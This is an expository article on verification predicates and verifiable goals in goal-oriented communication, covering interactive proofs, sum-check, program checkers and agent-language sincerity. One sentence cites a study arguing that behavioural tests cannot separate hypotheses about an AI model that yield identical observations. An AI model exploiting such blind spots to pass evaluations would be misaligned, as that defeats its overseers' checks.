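# Verification predicates and verifiable goals: certifying success without seeing inside a partner

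## The setting: a user, a partner and a record of what passed between them

A verification predicate is a yes-or-no test that a user runs on the record of its dealings with a partner. Apart from a tiny chance of error, it outputs yes only when the user has got what it wanted. A verifiable goal pairs such a test with a collection of ways to talk to the partner, which the user can try one after another. Both notions come from the theory of goal-oriented communication, a branch of theoretical computer science that Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan began at MIT in 2008. They asked how two parties with no common language could come to understand each other, and proposed measuring understanding by results. A user that needs help to reach a goal and can tell when it has succeeded can keep trying different ways of talking until one works. The theory is therefore largely about how a user can check that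 it has succeeded.

Juba and Sudan (2008, revised February 2009) gave the general definitions in *Universal Semantic Communication II*. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) rebuilt the theory in a more general form in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*. Both works use the example of a computer that has to print a document on a printer it has never used before. The computer has no information about which format the printer accepts. It can send any data over the cable, and at some point it has to decide whether the job is done.

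### The parties and the history

The computer here is the user, the party that has the goal and must judge success. The printer is the partner, the party whose help the user needs and whose insides it cannot see. (Juba and Sudan call them Bob and Alice; Goldreich and colleagues write "user" and "server".) Mathematically, each is a machine that works in rounds, using its current internal state and incoming messages to produce a new state and outgoing messages. The partner's rule can be written A(γ, β) = (γ′, α), meaning that in state γ, on receiving the message β, it moves to state γ′ and replies α. The user works the same way but also has a private input x, such as the document, and a private supply of random coin tosses R, and the partner controls neither. The user does not know which state the partner starts in, since the printer may be new or halfway through somebody else's job.

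Goldreich and colleagues add a third party, the world, which stands for everything outside the user and its partner. In their model, the document reaches the user as a message from the world, and the printed page is a message from the printer to the world. The user does not see the second message. For example, a computer whose printer is in another building sends a file and gets back, at best, a line of status text. If someone mounts a camera over the tray, the user also receives an image of the page as a message.

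The goal is a condition on what really happened. Juba and Sudan let it depend on the partner's states and the messages exchanged, but not on the user's internal workings. A user learning to talk to a strange partner must be free to change its own program, and a goal written in terms of the user's states would change whenever the program did. They give two versions of the printing goal. In the weak version, the printer must reach a state in which the command to print the current document produces that document. In the strong version, it must reach a state from which it would print any document correctly, including documents nobody has sent.

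The checker can use only the history, which consists of the messages the user sent and received, the user's computation, and the user's coin tosses. The goal ignores the user's internal states but can depend on the partner's, which are not in the history.

### Two errors, and how small an error has to be

A checker can accept a failure, as when the computer reports the job as done but the tray is empty, or refuse a success, as when the page is in the tray but the computer keeps sending files. Avoiding both errors is difficult, but a checker can avoid the first simply by always outputting no, or the second by always outputting yes, as Goldreich and colleagues remark of the running checks in their own theory.

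A check is sound if it almost never accepts when the goal is unmet. It is complete if an able and willing partner can almost always pass it when the claim at issue is true. The second definition includes the partner because a check may require evidence, and a true claim made without it will fail.

"Almost never" means with negligible probability. Let n be the size of the problem, such as the length of the document. An error probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below one over every fixed power of n, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n² is not. Repetition often brings the error down to 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose a partner helps the user to the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 2/3, whatever state earlier attempts have left the partner in. Juba and Sudan observe that the user can then reach this error by repeating the exchange a number of times proportional to n and taking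 a majority vote. By a standard bound on independent trials, about 12.5n repetitions are enough. For n = 40, about 500 exchanges bring the error below one in a trillion.

This strictness is needed because a user facing an unknown printer may have to try thousands of formats. If its check wrongly accepts one failure in a hundred, then after about seventy wrong formats there is an even chance that it has accepted one of them. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, point out that a yes from a test that can err is evidence for a fact, but how probable the fact then is also depends on how probable it was beforehand. If the same check accepts every real success, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about ten of every eleven acceptances will be false. With a negligible error rate, the user can run any number of checks up to a fixed power of n and the total risk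 is still negligible.

### When the history leaves the matter open

Some goals cannot be verified by any checker, however much computing power it has. Suppose two runs of the exchange leave the user with the same history, but the goal holds in only one of them. The checker has only the history to work from, so it must treat both runs the same way. Answering yes accepts the failed run, and answering no rejects the successful one. Randomizing the answer does not help. A checker that accepts this history with probability p errs with probability p in the failed run and 1 − p in the successful one, so at least one of these error probabilities is a half or more.

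A sound checker may therefore accept only when the goal holds in all the runs that fit what it observed, or in all but a negligible share of them. This exception covers unlucky coin tosses but not unlucky partners, because Juba and Sudan require the error to be negligible with each partner the user wants to allow for, taken singly, and they assign no probabilities to the partners. If even one allowed printer could produce the same messages with the goal unmet, the checker must not accept, however rare that printer is. This restriction is severe for the strong printing goal, because a printer that has handled 500 documents perfectly has given the same history as one with a hidden counter that will jam it at document 501. Unless the user has some reason to rule out the second machine, no sound checker can accept.

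Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proved the non-probabilistic version of this limit for any system of communicating machines. If a machine's action depends only on the information it holds, and a certain condition must be true whenever it acts, then the machine must know that the condition is true when it acts. Here "know" means only that the condition holds in every run the machine cannot tell apart from the actual one, and Moses applies the word even to the switch of a bedside lamp. If the machine acted without knowing, the condition would be false in some run that looks the same to it. The machine would act in that run too, violating the requirement that the condition be true whenever it acts. The limit on sound checkers is the case where the action is "accept" and the condition is "the goal is met".

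Moses also illustrates the drawback of this limit with a bank's cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. A customer with plenty of money arrives when the machine has lost its connection to the bank, and it turns her away. Refusing her is a mistake, but a machine that paid her would also pay a customer with an empty account on another day under the same conditions.

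What a user can conclude from a history depends on which runs are possible. In another of Moses's examples, four machines each hold a number, and one of them must print the largest. That machine holds 75, and its neighbour reports 100. If a third machine might hold 150, the first must not print 100. But if every machine follows a rule of passing along the larger of its own number and the number it has received, the same message is enough for the first machine to print 100. Similarly, each assumption a user makes about the partner rules out some runs and lets the checker accept more often, but if the assumption is false, the check may no longer be sound.

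Juba and Sudan give the simplest case of the problem. The partner tosses a fair coin, enters one of two states according to the result, and sends no message. The user's goal is to name the state. It can base its guess only on its own input and coin tosses, which are independent of the partner's coin. If it names the first state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, it is right with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 for any p. A faster computer would not help. Replacing the partner's coin with a fixed rule would not help either, because a partner that can work out a predictable user's guess can always enter the opposite state.

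Suppose we add a checker to the example, and it accepts with probability a. Everything it bases its output on is also independent of the partner's coin, so half of its acceptances fall on wrong guesses, and it accepts a failure with probability a/2. A sound checker must keep that probability negligible, so a must be negligible too, and the checker must almost always output no.

Goldreich and colleagues have a repeated version in which the world tosses a new coin each round and the user must predict every result. The chance of t correct predictions in a row is 2⁻ᵗ, which approaches zero as t grows. They then change the setting so that the world shows each result to the partner and the user must report it two rounds late. The user can now succeed every time with a partner that passes the results along, but it cannot certify that success from the messages alone. A partner that reverses every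 result sends a statistically identical stream of fair coin flips. The user succeeds with the first partner and fails with the second, and it cannot tell which has happened unless the world sends it some sign of how it is doing. A user may therefore be able to reach a goal with some partner without being able to check that it has done so.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI testing in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, noting that if two hypotheses about a model predict identical distributions of observations, no rule based on behaviour alone can tell them apart.

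### When the user cannot work out what the history settles

A user may be unable to tell whether it is succeeding because it lacks information or, as Goldreich and colleagues point out, because it lacks computing power. Moses notes that his notion of knowledge ignores computing power, because a machine counts as knowing whatever its information implies, however long the implication would take to compute.

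Halpern and Pucella distinguish what an agent's information determines, written K, from what the agent's own algorithm can establish, written X. One of their examples is an eavesdropper on messages in RSA, a cipher whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so the key determines the two primes. The eavesdropper therefore knows them in the sense of K, but not in the sense of X, because it cannot factor the product. Halpern and Pucella let the algorithm output "Yes", "No" or "?", and they call it sound when its definite answers agree with K. A sound algorithm with little time may output "?" very often.

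So, leaving negligible errors aside, a sound check accepts a run only if its history establishes that the goal is met. The check can miss successful runs for two reasons. In some, the history doesn't contain enough information to establish success. In others it does, but the user lacks the computing power to work this out. A faster user can recognise more successful runs of the second kind, but not of the first.

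The usual standard for what a user can feasibly compute is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps on a problem of size n stays below some fixed power of n. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (May 2025) describes the class P, roughly, as the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of time, and PSPACE as the corresponding class for memory. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, since a fast program has no time to fill much memory. Complexity theorists suspect that PSPACE is far larger, because a program can reuse memory but not time, but nobody had proved it when the article appeared. PSPACE matters here because it marks the limit of what a polynomial-time user can do with the help of an immensely powerful partner.

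Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives a plain example of the computational obstacle. Someone at Facebook's parent company has the complete list of who is friends with whom and must find 300 users who are all friends with one another. The list contains the answer, and trying every group of 300 in turn would find it using little memory, since the program can discard each group before trying the next. But there are far too many groups to try, and according to the post, nobody knows a significantly faster method. Whether problems of this kind can be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

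A partner can help the user past this obstacle by sending 300 names. The user then needs only to look up 44,850 pairs in the friendship list, and the sender's identity and motive don't matter because the check depends only on the list. The silent partner with the coin cannot offer comparable evidence. Even if it announced its state, a partner in the opposite state could send the same announcement. The claim that the network contains no such group of 300 falls between these cases. The friendship list settles it completely, but there is no obvious set of names that a partner could send to show it.

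## Checking an untrusted partner before 2008: proofs, program checkers and agent languages

A partner can convince a user that a network contains no group of 300 mutual friends, even though it has no list of names to send as evidence. To be convinced, the user has to ask questions the partner cannot predict. Complexity theorists worked out how to choose such questions in the 1980s and early 1990s. Their results show how much a user with modest computing power can check without trusting the partner.

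### Interactive proofs

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, introduce the idea with a tasting. Marla says she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one of each into unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and names them. They do this fifty times. If Marla is only guessing, the chance that she is right every time is 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion, so fifty correct answers convince Arthur even if he cannot taste the difference himself.

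Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff gave the general definition in 1985. In their terms the user is the "verifier" and the partner the "prover". The claim at issue is that the answer to some yes-or-no question is yes. The user works in polynomial time and can toss coins, while the partner may have unlimited computing power. An exchange between them is an interactive proof if it meets two conditions:

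- If the claim is true, some partner makes the user accept with probability at least 2/3.
- If the claim is false, every partner, whatever its strategy, makes the user accept with probability at most 1/3.

These are completeness and soundness, with error rates that the user can make negligible by repeating the exchange.

If the user flipped no coins, a partner could predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the user could check this script without asking anything. Arora and Barak show that such a user can be convinced only of claims in NP, the class of claims that have a short piece of evidence, such as the 300 names, that a user can check quickly. A user that insists on never accepting a false claim is also limited to NP, even with coins, so questioning the partner doesn't extend the range of claims it can check.

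A standard example uses graphs, which are networks of numbered points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one produces the other. A partner can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renumbering. An interactive proof can show that they are not isomorphic without going through every renumbering, of which there are more than two quintillion for graphs of only 20 points. The user secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its numbering and sends the result, and the partner must say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough partner can always tell. If they are, the shuffled graph gives no information about the user's choice, so any partner is right with probability at most 1/2.

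The partner must not see the user's coin here, or it could just repeat the result. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that secrecy is never necessary. Any interactive proof can be replaced by one, at most two messages longer, in which the user only tosses coins and announces the results. For the two graphs, the replacement depends on how many graphs are renumberings of either one. If neither graph has any symmetry, this collection has n! members when the two are isomorphic and twice as many when they are not. The user announces a random rule for sorting graphs into bins and names one bin. The partner must then find a member of the collection in that bin and give the renumbering to prove that it belongs. The partner succeeds noticeably more often when the collection is larger, so after enough trials the user can tell which case it is.

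### The sum-check protocol

Counting also gives a general way to prove that something does not exist, since a partner that can prove how many solutions a problem has can prove that it has none. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990, makes this possible by letting a user check the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up.

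As a small example of the method, let g(x, y) = xy + x + 1, with arithmetic modulo 101, so 0 follows 100. The partner claims to know the sum of g over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the true sum is 7.

The user first asks for the polynomial that results from adding over y while leaving x open. The honest reply is

g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = (X + 1) + (2X + 1) = 3X + 2.

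The user checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 5, add up to the claimed 7. Then it draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 10. At 10 the polynomial equals 32, so the partner has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 32. The partner sends g(10, Y) = 10Y + 11, and the user checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 21, add up to 32. The user draws a second random number, say 6, and computes g(10, 6) for itself. The result is 71, which is also the value of 10Y + 11 at 6, so the user accepts.

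Suppose instead that the partner claims a sum of 8. The correct polynomial, 3X + 2, would expose the false claim at once, so the partner must send a different one, such as 4X + 2, whose values 2 and 6 add up to 8. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at 0. When the user draws 10, the false line gives 42 instead of the true value, 32, so the partner must now defend 42. It may send 20Y + 11, whose values 11 and 31 add up to 42. This line also meets the true one, 10Y + 11, only at 0. When the user draws 6, the partner's line gives 131, which is 30 modulo 101, but g(10, 6) is 71, so the user rejects the claim.

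The partner thus has at most a 1/101 chance of escaping detection in each round, so the false claim survives with probability at most 2/101. In Arora and Barak's version, the user adds up the last two values itself instead of asking for the second line, so the partner can escape detection only in the first round. Either way, the user must refuse any polynomial of higher degree than the honest one could have. If the partner could use degree 100, it could send a polynomial that equals 3X + 2 everywhere except at 0, where it equals 3. The claim of 8 would then survive the first round with probability 100/101.

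To apply the protocol to logic, the user turns a formula into a polynomial. "x and y" becomes XY, "not x" becomes 1 − X, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y). When every variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so its sum over all such settings is the number that satisfy the formula. For example, the user can write a formula that has a satisfying setting exactly when a network contains a group of 300 mutual friends. The partner then proves that no such group exists by proving that the sum is zero.

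For example, a formula with 40 variables and 170 clauses, each joining three variables or their negations by "or", has about a trillion possible settings. The two parties work modulo a prime larger than 2⁴⁰, so that a count above zero cannot wrap round to zero. In each of 40 rounds, the partner sends a polynomial of degree at most 510, and a false one can agree with the correct one at no more than 510 points. The total chance that a false claim escapes detection is therefore below two in a hundred million. Trying settings at random could not give this assurance, because the formula might be true for just one setting in the trillion. The wider range of numbers spreads the error out, because two different polynomials of low degree can agree on nearly all inputs of 0 and 1 but disagree almost everywhere over a large range.

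The problem also arises in practice. A SAT solver searches for a setting of the variables that satisfies a formula, and many solvers support the answer "there is none" with a written proof, or certificate. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) deals with a solver on a powerful, untrusted machine whose certificates may be too long for the user to download. A user limited to time polynomial in the size of the formula could always read and check a certificate only if NP = coNP, that is, only if claims of absence always had short evidence too. The user instead asks the machine random questions about the certificate.

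### How far questioning can reach

Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. He announced the theorem, IP = PSPACE, in 1990 and published it in full in 1992. IP is the class of problems whose yes answers have interactive proofs.

A typical PSPACE problem asks whether the first player can force a win in a game of n moves, that is, whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on until the player wins. The translation to polynomials turns "there is" into a sum and "for every" into a product. Each product can double the degree, so after 40 of them the partner would have to send a polynomial with about a trillion coefficients. Arora and Barak explain how to keep the degree low. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so between steps the two parties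 can replace every power of a variable with the variable itself. This doesn't change the values at 0 and 1, but it adds rounds.

The other half of the theorem is that a computer with polynomial memory and no partner could settle any claim that the user can check by questioning. Given the user's program, the computer can work out the partner's best strategy by going through all possible conversations, reusing the same memory for each. Even a partner that could solve problems no computer can solve therefore could not convince the user of anything more. Juba and Sudan found the same limit for their user, who shares no language with the partner. The partner can help this user with a computational problem only if the problem is in PSPACE. Juba and Sudan later used interactive proofs to build verification predicates.

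This limit applies to a user with one partner. A user that can question two partners who cannot communicate during the exchange can check claims in NEXP, a class that complexity theorists believe is much larger. It contains problems whose yes answers have evidence that may be exponentially long. Arora and Barak compare the method to police interrogating two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed on a story, but neither can adjust an answer to fit what the other has just been asked.

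### When checking is provably cheaper than computing

The value of these proofs depends on the unproved belief that PSPACE is larger than P. If the two were equal, the user could solve every problem in PSPACE without a partner. For one everyday calculation, however, mathematicians can now prove that checking an answer takes less computation than finding it.

The calculation multiplies two matrices, A and B, which are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B and takes n multiplications, so the obvious method takes n³ in all. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C in about n² steps. The user picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of these three products involves a matrix and a single column,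 so it takes only n² multiplications.

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the partner sends 51 in place of the 50. With r = (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15), and A times this is (41, 93). The partner's table gives (41, 94), so the user catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43) and the user misses it. The check detects this error exactly when the second coin comes up 1. In general, once the other coins are fixed, at most one of the two values of a coin that multiplies a wrong entry can hide the error, so each trial catches a false product with probability at least 1/2. A user that draws its random numbers from a trillion possibilities instead of two reduces the chance of a miss to one in a trillion in a single trial.

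Until 2026, nobody knew whether this check was faster than computing the product. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how Volker Strassen reduced the number of operations from n³ to about n^2.81 in 1969, and how later methods reached about n^2.371 by 2024. The best lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and many researchers expected that methods arbitrarily close to n² existed. In that case, computing the product would have taken hardly more operations than checking it.

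In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-discovered method for multiplying n×n matrices in about n^2.25 operations. Several mathematicians rederived the result in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit procedure. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a smaller exponent. For every n ≥ 2, any procedure built from arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

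Freivalds' check with the wider range of random numbers takes 3n² multiplications, which is less than the lower bound for computing the product once n exceeds 1,296. For n = 10,000, the check takes 300 million multiplications, while any method of computing the product takes at least 500 million. This proven advantage is modest and grows only with the fourth root of n. The practical advantage at this size is far larger, because the obvious method takes a trillion multiplications.

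The exponent result also shows that a checker certifies only the statement it is given. OpenAI supplied a version of its proof for Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, together with a short file that states the theorem. A reader can leave the 111-page argument to the computer but still has to read the file to see what was proved. The statement there covers procedures without division, while the theorem in the paper also allows division. Maier explains that this makes little difference for the exponent, because Strassen had shown how to remove divisions over infinite number systems without changing it.

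### Program checkers

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) applied the idea of questioning to ordinary software. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is correct on all inputs, so they set out to check one answer at a time by running the program on other inputs and testing whether its answers were consistent.

Suppose a program P is meant to perform some task, and we want to check its answer on an input x. A checker is a polynomial-time procedure that can toss coins and run P as often as its time allows. In Arora and Barak's definition, it must accept P's answer on x with probability at least 2/3 if P is correct on every input, and with probability below 1/3 if that answer is wrong. The definition guarantees nothing when P is right on x but wrong on some other input. The checker may then reject a correct answer, although P does have a fault.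 The method treats P as a black box, and *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) stresses that only the program's inputs and outputs are studied.

The checker for graph isomorphism handles the program's two possible answers differently. If the program declares two graphs isomorphic, the user attaches a distinctive cluster of new points to point 1 of the first graph. The user then attaches an identical cluster to each point of the second graph in turn, asking the program each time whether the two enlarged graphs are isomorphic. A correct program must answer yes for some point, which the user pairs with point 1. The user repeats this for point 2 with a different cluster, and so on. For graphs of 20 points, at most 210 questions yield a complete renumbering, which the user checks edge by edge. If the program answers no for every candidate, or the renumbering fails, the user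 has found a bug.

If the program has declared the graphs not isomorphic, the user runs the interactive proof with the program as the partner. The user picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its numbering to get a new graph H, and asks the program whether H is isomorphic to the first graph. The answer should be yes if H came from the first graph and no if it came from the second. Suppose the program is wrong because both graphs are chains of four points, one running 1–2–3–4 and the other 2–4–1–3. A chain of four points can be numbered in twelve different ways, and after the shuffle all twelve are equally likely, whichever graph the user picked. The program's answer therefore matches the user's choice only half the time. Twenty rounds reduce the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million.

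The definition of a checker assumes that the program has no memory, so that the same input always produces the same output. The graph isomorphism checker would work even without this assumption, since a program that recorded every earlier question still could not tell which graph H came from. Checkers that compare one answer with another need the assumption. Suppose a program should multiply its input by some fixed number modulo 101. The user picks random numbers a and b, asks for the answers on a, b and a + b, and checks that the first two add up to the third. A memoryless program will often fail this test if its answers are far from multiplication by any fixed number. A program with memory can pass without multiplying by a fixed number, because it can give two arbitrary answers, such as 17 and 60, detect that the third input is the sum of the first two inputs, and reply 77.

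Assuming that a program has no memory greatly extends what a user can check. Hirahara notes in *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) that the hardest problems in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, have checkers. EXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is larger. If they are right, a user can check a memoryless program's answers to some questions on which no single partner with memory could convince the user. A memoryless program can play both suspects in the interrogation because it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. The user with a printer cannot assume this, since the printer's state may change with every message.

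Checkers also exist for the hardest problems in PSPACE and for the permanent, a number computed from a matrix in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. The search for such checkers led to the interactive proof for the permanent. Hirahara also gives an upper limit on which problems can have checkers: both yes and no answers must have evidence of at most exponential length that a user could verify in exponential time.

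The best-known gap concerns NP-complete problems. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) defines these as the problems in NP to which one can translate every other problem in NP in polynomial time. The first known example was SAT, which asks whether a formula has a satisfying setting. Half of a checker for SAT is easy to build. If the program reports that a formula is satisfiable, the user sets the first variable to true and asks the program whether the formula is still satisfiable. If it isn't, the user sets that variable to false instead. The user then repeats this for each remaining variable. With 40 variables, 40 such questions produce a complete setting, which the user can test. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to check, because the sum-check protocol needs a partner that can count satisfying settings, and this program reports only whether any exist.

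Blum and Kannan asked whether SAT has a checker. Mahmoody and Xiao wrote in the 2010 revision of *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* (2009) that the question had been open for twenty years and that there was no widely held belief about the answer. Hirahara still described it as unknown in 2015. A proof that SAT has no checker would also prove that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, the user could solve SAT without help and check any answer against the result. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, so nobody had proved by then that SAT has no checker.

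Mahmoody and Xiao showed that several other hoped-for results would imply that SAT has a checker. They use Richard Beigel's theorem that if each of two problems can be solved with a program for the other, then either both have checkers or neither does. SAT and the search for a Nash equilibrium might be such a pair. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in a game from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. One always exists, and a user can quickly test a proposed one, so the search problem has a checker. A SAT program can be used to find equilibria. If someone showed that a program for finding equilibria could also be used to solve SAT, even by a randomized method, SAT would have a checker too. Mahmoody and Xiao take this as a sign that such a result will be hard to prove with standard techniques.

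Hirahara considered an easier situation, in which the user has two programs and knows that at least one is correct on all inputs, but not which. When the programs agree, their answer is right. When they disagree on SAT, the user takes the program that answers "satisfiable" and uses it to fill in the variables as before. If the resulting assignment works, the formula is satisfiable; otherwise that program is faulty and the other must be right. The user can therefore rely on an "unsatisfiable" answer despite having no known way to check it directly. The same method works with more than two programs, as long as at least one is correct, because the user can keep comparing two that disagree and discarding the faulty one. Hirahara also proved that, for some very hard problems, a user can get the right answer from two such programs, but no checker exists unless two complexity classes that seem different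 are equal.

### Being right and being able to prove it

In the sum-check protocol, a partner has to count the settings that satisfy a formula to prove that there are none. Arora and Barak point out that many interactive proofs require more ability from the partner than answering the original question does. A partner may therefore have the right answer and still be unable to convince the user.

Mihir Bellare and Goldwasser studied this gap in 1994, in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*. They called an interactive proof competitive if an honest partner can carry out its side in polynomial time, given only the ability to decide the problem in question. The proof that a formula is satisfiable is competitive, because a partner that can decide SAT can find a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. The secret-coin proof that two graphs are not isomorphic is also competitive, because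 the partner only has to decide which of the two graphs a shuffled copy matches. In the public-coin proof of the same claim, the partner must search for a graph that falls in a particular bin, which seems harder than deciding isomorphism.

Arora and Barak describe it as an open problem whether a partner weaker than one that can count would be enough to prove formulas unsatisfiable. Shamir's protocol does better for the hardest problems in PSPACE, because computing the partner's replies takes only polynomial memory, so a partner that can decide these problems can also compute the replies. These problems therefore have checkers, since a program can serve as the partner in checking its own answers whenever competitive proofs exist for both its yes answers and its no answers.

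Under assumptions about computations that take doubly exponential time, Bellare and Goldwasser constructed problems in NP for which proving a yes answer is harder than deciding it, even when the user can ask questions. They also constructed problems in NP that have no checker. These problems are artificial, and the results do not settle the case of SAT. But if the assumptions hold, a user that always demands a proof will sometimes reject an honest partner whose answer is correct.

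### Agent languages and hidden beliefs

Designers of software agents faced a different version of the problem in the 1990s. They wanted programs written by different companies to exchange information and make deals, which required a common language. The two main proposals were KQML and a standard issued in 1997 by an industry body called FIPA. Both provided message types such as "inform", with rules about when an agent could properly send them. An agent that informed another of something was supposed to believe it, a requirement called the sincerity condition. The designers wrote such rules in formal logics of belief, desire and intention.

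In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) asked how anyone could tell whether an agent was obeying a language's semantics. Suppose the semantics require an agent to report only what it believes. One seller's agent reports that a part is in stock when its records show the part on the shelf, and another sends the same message when its records show the shelf is empty. A buyer that sees only the messages cannot tell which agent has broken the rule.

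In Wooldridge's framework, the observer can read an agent's program as well as its messages. A language is verifiable if the observer can decide from the program's text whether the agent meets the conditions attached to the messages it sends. For practical purposes, the decision should take only polynomial time. He concluded that KQML and the FIPA language both fail this test. The logic behind the FIPA rules is so expressive that no algorithm can always decide whether one statement follows from another. It is also unclear what it would mean for an ordinary program to have a belief in the sense of that logic.

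His remedy was to define the meaning of messages in terms of program states. "The agent believes the part is in stock" might then mean that the agent's variables have certain values. He constructed two such languages in which conformance is decidable, but checking it is coNP-complete, as hard as showing that no assignment of truth values satisfies a logical formula. The remedy also requires access to the agent's program, which a buyer dealing with another company's agent usually lacks.

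Munindar Singh drew a more radical conclusion in the same year, in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*. He argued that agents from different makers need rules about their public dealings, and that a language should describe the commitments that messages create. On this view, an agent that promises a buyer delivery by Friday is committed to it, whatever the agent believes or intends. If nothing arrives by Friday, the buyer can show from the record that the agent has broken its commitment.

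There is still a case for rules about beliefs. A buyer that asks whether a part is in stock wants to know what the seller's records show so that it can plan. If the seller only has to pay compensation for a false statement, it may find the statement worth making. A company that writes all the agents in its system can also enforce sincerity by inspecting their code, so rules about beliefs suit it better than they suit strangers, who cannot inspect each other's code.

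Commitments do not remove every difficulty either, because a partner cannot always check whether a public promise was kept. A buyer can check a promise to deliver a parcel by seeing whether it arrives. But if the seller promises to delete the buyer's address from its files, the buyer will receive the same confirmation whether or not the seller deletes it.

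## Verification predicates and verifiable goals defined, 2008–2009

The designers of KQML and the FIPA language wanted to give software agents a common language. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Universal Semantic Communication I*, asked whether two parties could communicate without one. They presented the paper at a conference in 2008. Their question was about language, but the definitions in the report that followed concern what a user can check.

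### Why a user without a common language has to check

Connecting a new printer is a small, familiar example of the problem. The computer and the printer have no common format until we install a driver written by someone who knew both machines. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, a first draft of the paper, Juba and Sudan (2007) list the drawbacks of relying on such third parties: computers spend time downloading languages, the drivers contain mistakes, and viruses arrive with the downloads. Juba and Sudan asked whether the two machines could instead work out how to communicate by themselves.

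Juba and Sudan concluded that a theory has to accept exchanges the user cannot distinguish from successes, even if the two parties do not arrive at the translation a bilingual third party would have given them. Suppose the partner's word for "left" means "right", its word for "clockwise" means "anticlockwise", and every similar pair is also swapped. The conversation can make perfect sense to both sides, and neither may ever have a way to notice the swap. But this can't be the whole criterion, because a user cannot distinguish one silent partner from another either, and nobody would call silence a success. Juba and Sudan therefore asked what the user hopes to get out of the conversation.

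Their first answer was a computation. The user is a polynomial-time program that needs a yes-or-no answer to a hard question, such as whether its computer has a virus. The partner can work out the answer, but the user is not given a way to ask the question or interpret the reply. It can try many ways of doing both, but the wrong ones also produce a yes or no that looks just like a correct answer, so trial and error is useless unless the user can check the answers.

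Sudan's slides for a 2009 talk, *Universal Semantic Communication*, contrast this situation, where the user may trust the server but does not understand it, with cryptography, where the user understands the server but does not trust it. Checking the answer catches errors in both cases, because a user that reads an honest "yes" as "no" ends up with the same false answer as a user whose server lied. Interactive proofs, which complexity theorists devised to deal with liars, are therefore also useful against misunderstanding.

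The slides also list objections to the first paper. One was that computation is not why people communicate, and that hardly anyone wants to talk to a server that can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. A general theory needed a definition of a goal that covered printing a page as well as computing an answer.

### The goal

Deciding what a goal should depend on is surprisingly hard. Sudan rules out the user's behaviour, because the user has to change its behaviour to suit the partner, and the partner may change its behaviour too. He also rules out the messages alone, because two printers may need quite different messages to produce the same page.

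In the 2009 report, Juba and Sudan call the goal a "meta-goal" and define it as a function

G : E × (Γ × (Σ∗)ᵏ × (Σ∗)ˡ)ⁿ → {0, 1}.

Here Γ is the set of states the partner can be in, and Σ∗ is the set of all finite messages. For each of n rounds, G takes the partner's state and the messages the user received on its k incoming channels and sent on its l outgoing channels. G also takes an element of the set E, which is the partner itself, meaning the whole rule by which it changes state and replies. (The report allows a wider "environment" here, which may also contain other machines.) The value 1 means that the user has what it wanted at round n.

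Some goals, such as the strong printing goal, concern how the partner would respond to messages that nobody has sent. G therefore needs the partner's rule, because a list of past states and messages does not include those responses.

The user has two private channels, one that brings its input x, such as a document or a formula, and one that carries its answer. If the user wants to compute a function f, then G = 1 exactly when the user's last private output is f(x). G therefore depends only on the user's input and final answer, so two users with different programs do equally well if they give the same answer to the same input.

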